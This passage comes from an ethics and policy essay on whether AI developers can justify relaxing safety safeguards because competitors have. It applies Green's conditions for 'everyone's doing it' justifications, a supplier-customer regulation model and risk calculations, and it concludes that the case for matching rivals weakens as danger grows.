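The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They then looked for patterns they had not planned to test, so the findings that follow need to be replicated. In their fullest analyses, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback, so the game does not show how readily people endanger others to keep up.

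Restraint by one company can also make another less careful, if the two are supplier and customer rather than rivals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, that adapts it. Suppose that without a rule the developer brings the product's safety to 6 on some scale and the specialist raises it to 10. A law then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 9. The developer can now stop at 3, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference, and the product ends up at 9 instead of 10.

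Such a rule backfires only when the required level is no higher than what the companies would have reached anyway. A suitable standard for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off, because each can invest without worrying that the other will rely on that investment instead of making its own. Laufer and colleagues do not model competing developers, but their result is another reason to doubt a rule that binds only some of the companies responsible for a risk.

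### Green's conditions applied to a developer

Green's test fits a developer whose rival has dropped a safeguard quite well, though the developer will usually have trouble passing.

First, keeping the safeguard must unavoidably cause the developer serious harm. A leading company can lose some customers or release a model a month late without serious harm, just as Green's multinational can absorb a delay. OpenAI accepted slower releases in the autumn of 2026, which suggests it did not expect the delays to ruin it. A company that depends on its next round of investment could be in more danger. But *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* counts only unavoidable harm, so even that company would first have to look for a cheaper safeguard or for customers who value a reliable product.

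Whether the developer meets the second condition, that joining in must not cause significantly more harm to others, depends on the facts behind the table's figures. An extra 1.94 percentage points is about one more severe incident for every fifty developers who make the same choice. If "severe" means many deaths, that harm is significant, and the case resembles that of the infant formula manufacturers. If the incidents are embarrassing but harmless, or if dangerous users have already moved to the rival, the developer may meet the condition.

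Green's third condition is that joining in must not lead others to do something as bad or worse. Green asks a secret briber to imagine a public rule, but a developer with a matching clause has published one, and competitors can plan around it. If every developer adopts the same rule, one careless company can lower the safeguards of the whole industry, even if each keeps a floor like OpenAI's.

The fourth condition is that refusing would not lead others to refuse. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that this is most likely to hold when the risk of disaster is low, since both firms then race whatever happens. At higher risk, a rival has its own reasons to slow down and is more likely to respond to restraint. Higher risk also makes the second condition harder to meet. A developer's case for matching its rivals therefore gets weaker as the danger grows, whereas people who argue from the importance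 of winning usually claim the reverse.

This conclusion depends on rivals sharing the careful developer's view of the risk. A hostile government might not believe in the danger, or might think winning is worth the risk, and so would race even where the model predicts restraint. The careful developer would then meet the fourth condition but still have to deal with the harm it adds.

### Staying at the frontier to make it safer

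The best argument for matching in AI appeals to Green's fifth condition, that refusing would lead others to act more harmfully. A careful developer that stays among the leaders can study how the most capable systems fail, show governments which safeguards work, and serve customers who would otherwise use a less careful rival's product. If it insists on a costly safeguard and falls behind, it loses much of its ability to do these things, so it may have to give up one safeguard now to protect people better later.

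An AI developer has a stronger argument for matching its competitors than a bribing contractor does. A contractor who pays a bribe to build a safe bridge protects only the people who cross it, but other developers can copy a published safety technique.

In the earlier figures, dropping the safeguard raises the total risk from 3.97 to 5.91 percent if the developer's users would have stayed even if it had kept the safeguard. To offset this increase, its later research would have to cut each system's risk by a third, from 3 percent to 2 percent, which would bring the total to 3.96 percent. That depends on the rival adopting the results, and a rival that has already dropped one safeguard to move faster may not want to add another. If only the careful developer uses them, the total is still 4.94 percent.

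The argument is much stronger if keeping the safeguard would drive away all the developer's users. The risk is then 5.91 percent either way, so any useful research makes matching competitors the better choice. A developer that relies on this argument therefore needs good evidence that it would lose its position, not just a general sense that competition is fierce.

It would also have to show that no less harmful choice would keep it at the frontier, that its research will reduce the risk by enough, and that rivals will use that research. Suppose an impartial judge thought each of the four claims was 80 percent likely, independently of the others. The chance that all four are true would be 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 percent. That is less likely than not, and Green demands proof beyond reasonable doubt.

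Several AI developers can each claim, like Green's brewery, to be the most responsible firm in the market. They can't all be right, and each profits from believing its own claim. The Manhattan Project's scientists had less to gain personally, yet they still seem to have overestimated how close Germany was to building a bomb.

One can reasonably object that this standard is too high. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they consider it much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. But an AI developer may cause a disaster by wrongly dropping a safeguard, or may wrongly keep it and lose out to a company that causes a worse disaster. If the two errors are equally bad, it seems more sensible to choose the option with the lower overall risk, even when the evidence is far from certain.

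This objection somewhat weakens the case for Green's exact wording. But his high standard also protects against biased judgement, and a developer deciding whether to relax its own rules is highly biased. A lower standard would be easier to accept if somebody with nothing to gain applied it, such as an independent evaluator who had seen both companies' systems.

Many safeguards also fall outside the argument because they take too little time to threaten a developer's lead. To justify removing a particular safeguard, a developer would have to show that keeping it would slow it down enough to lose the lead, and that removing it would do less harm than falling behind.
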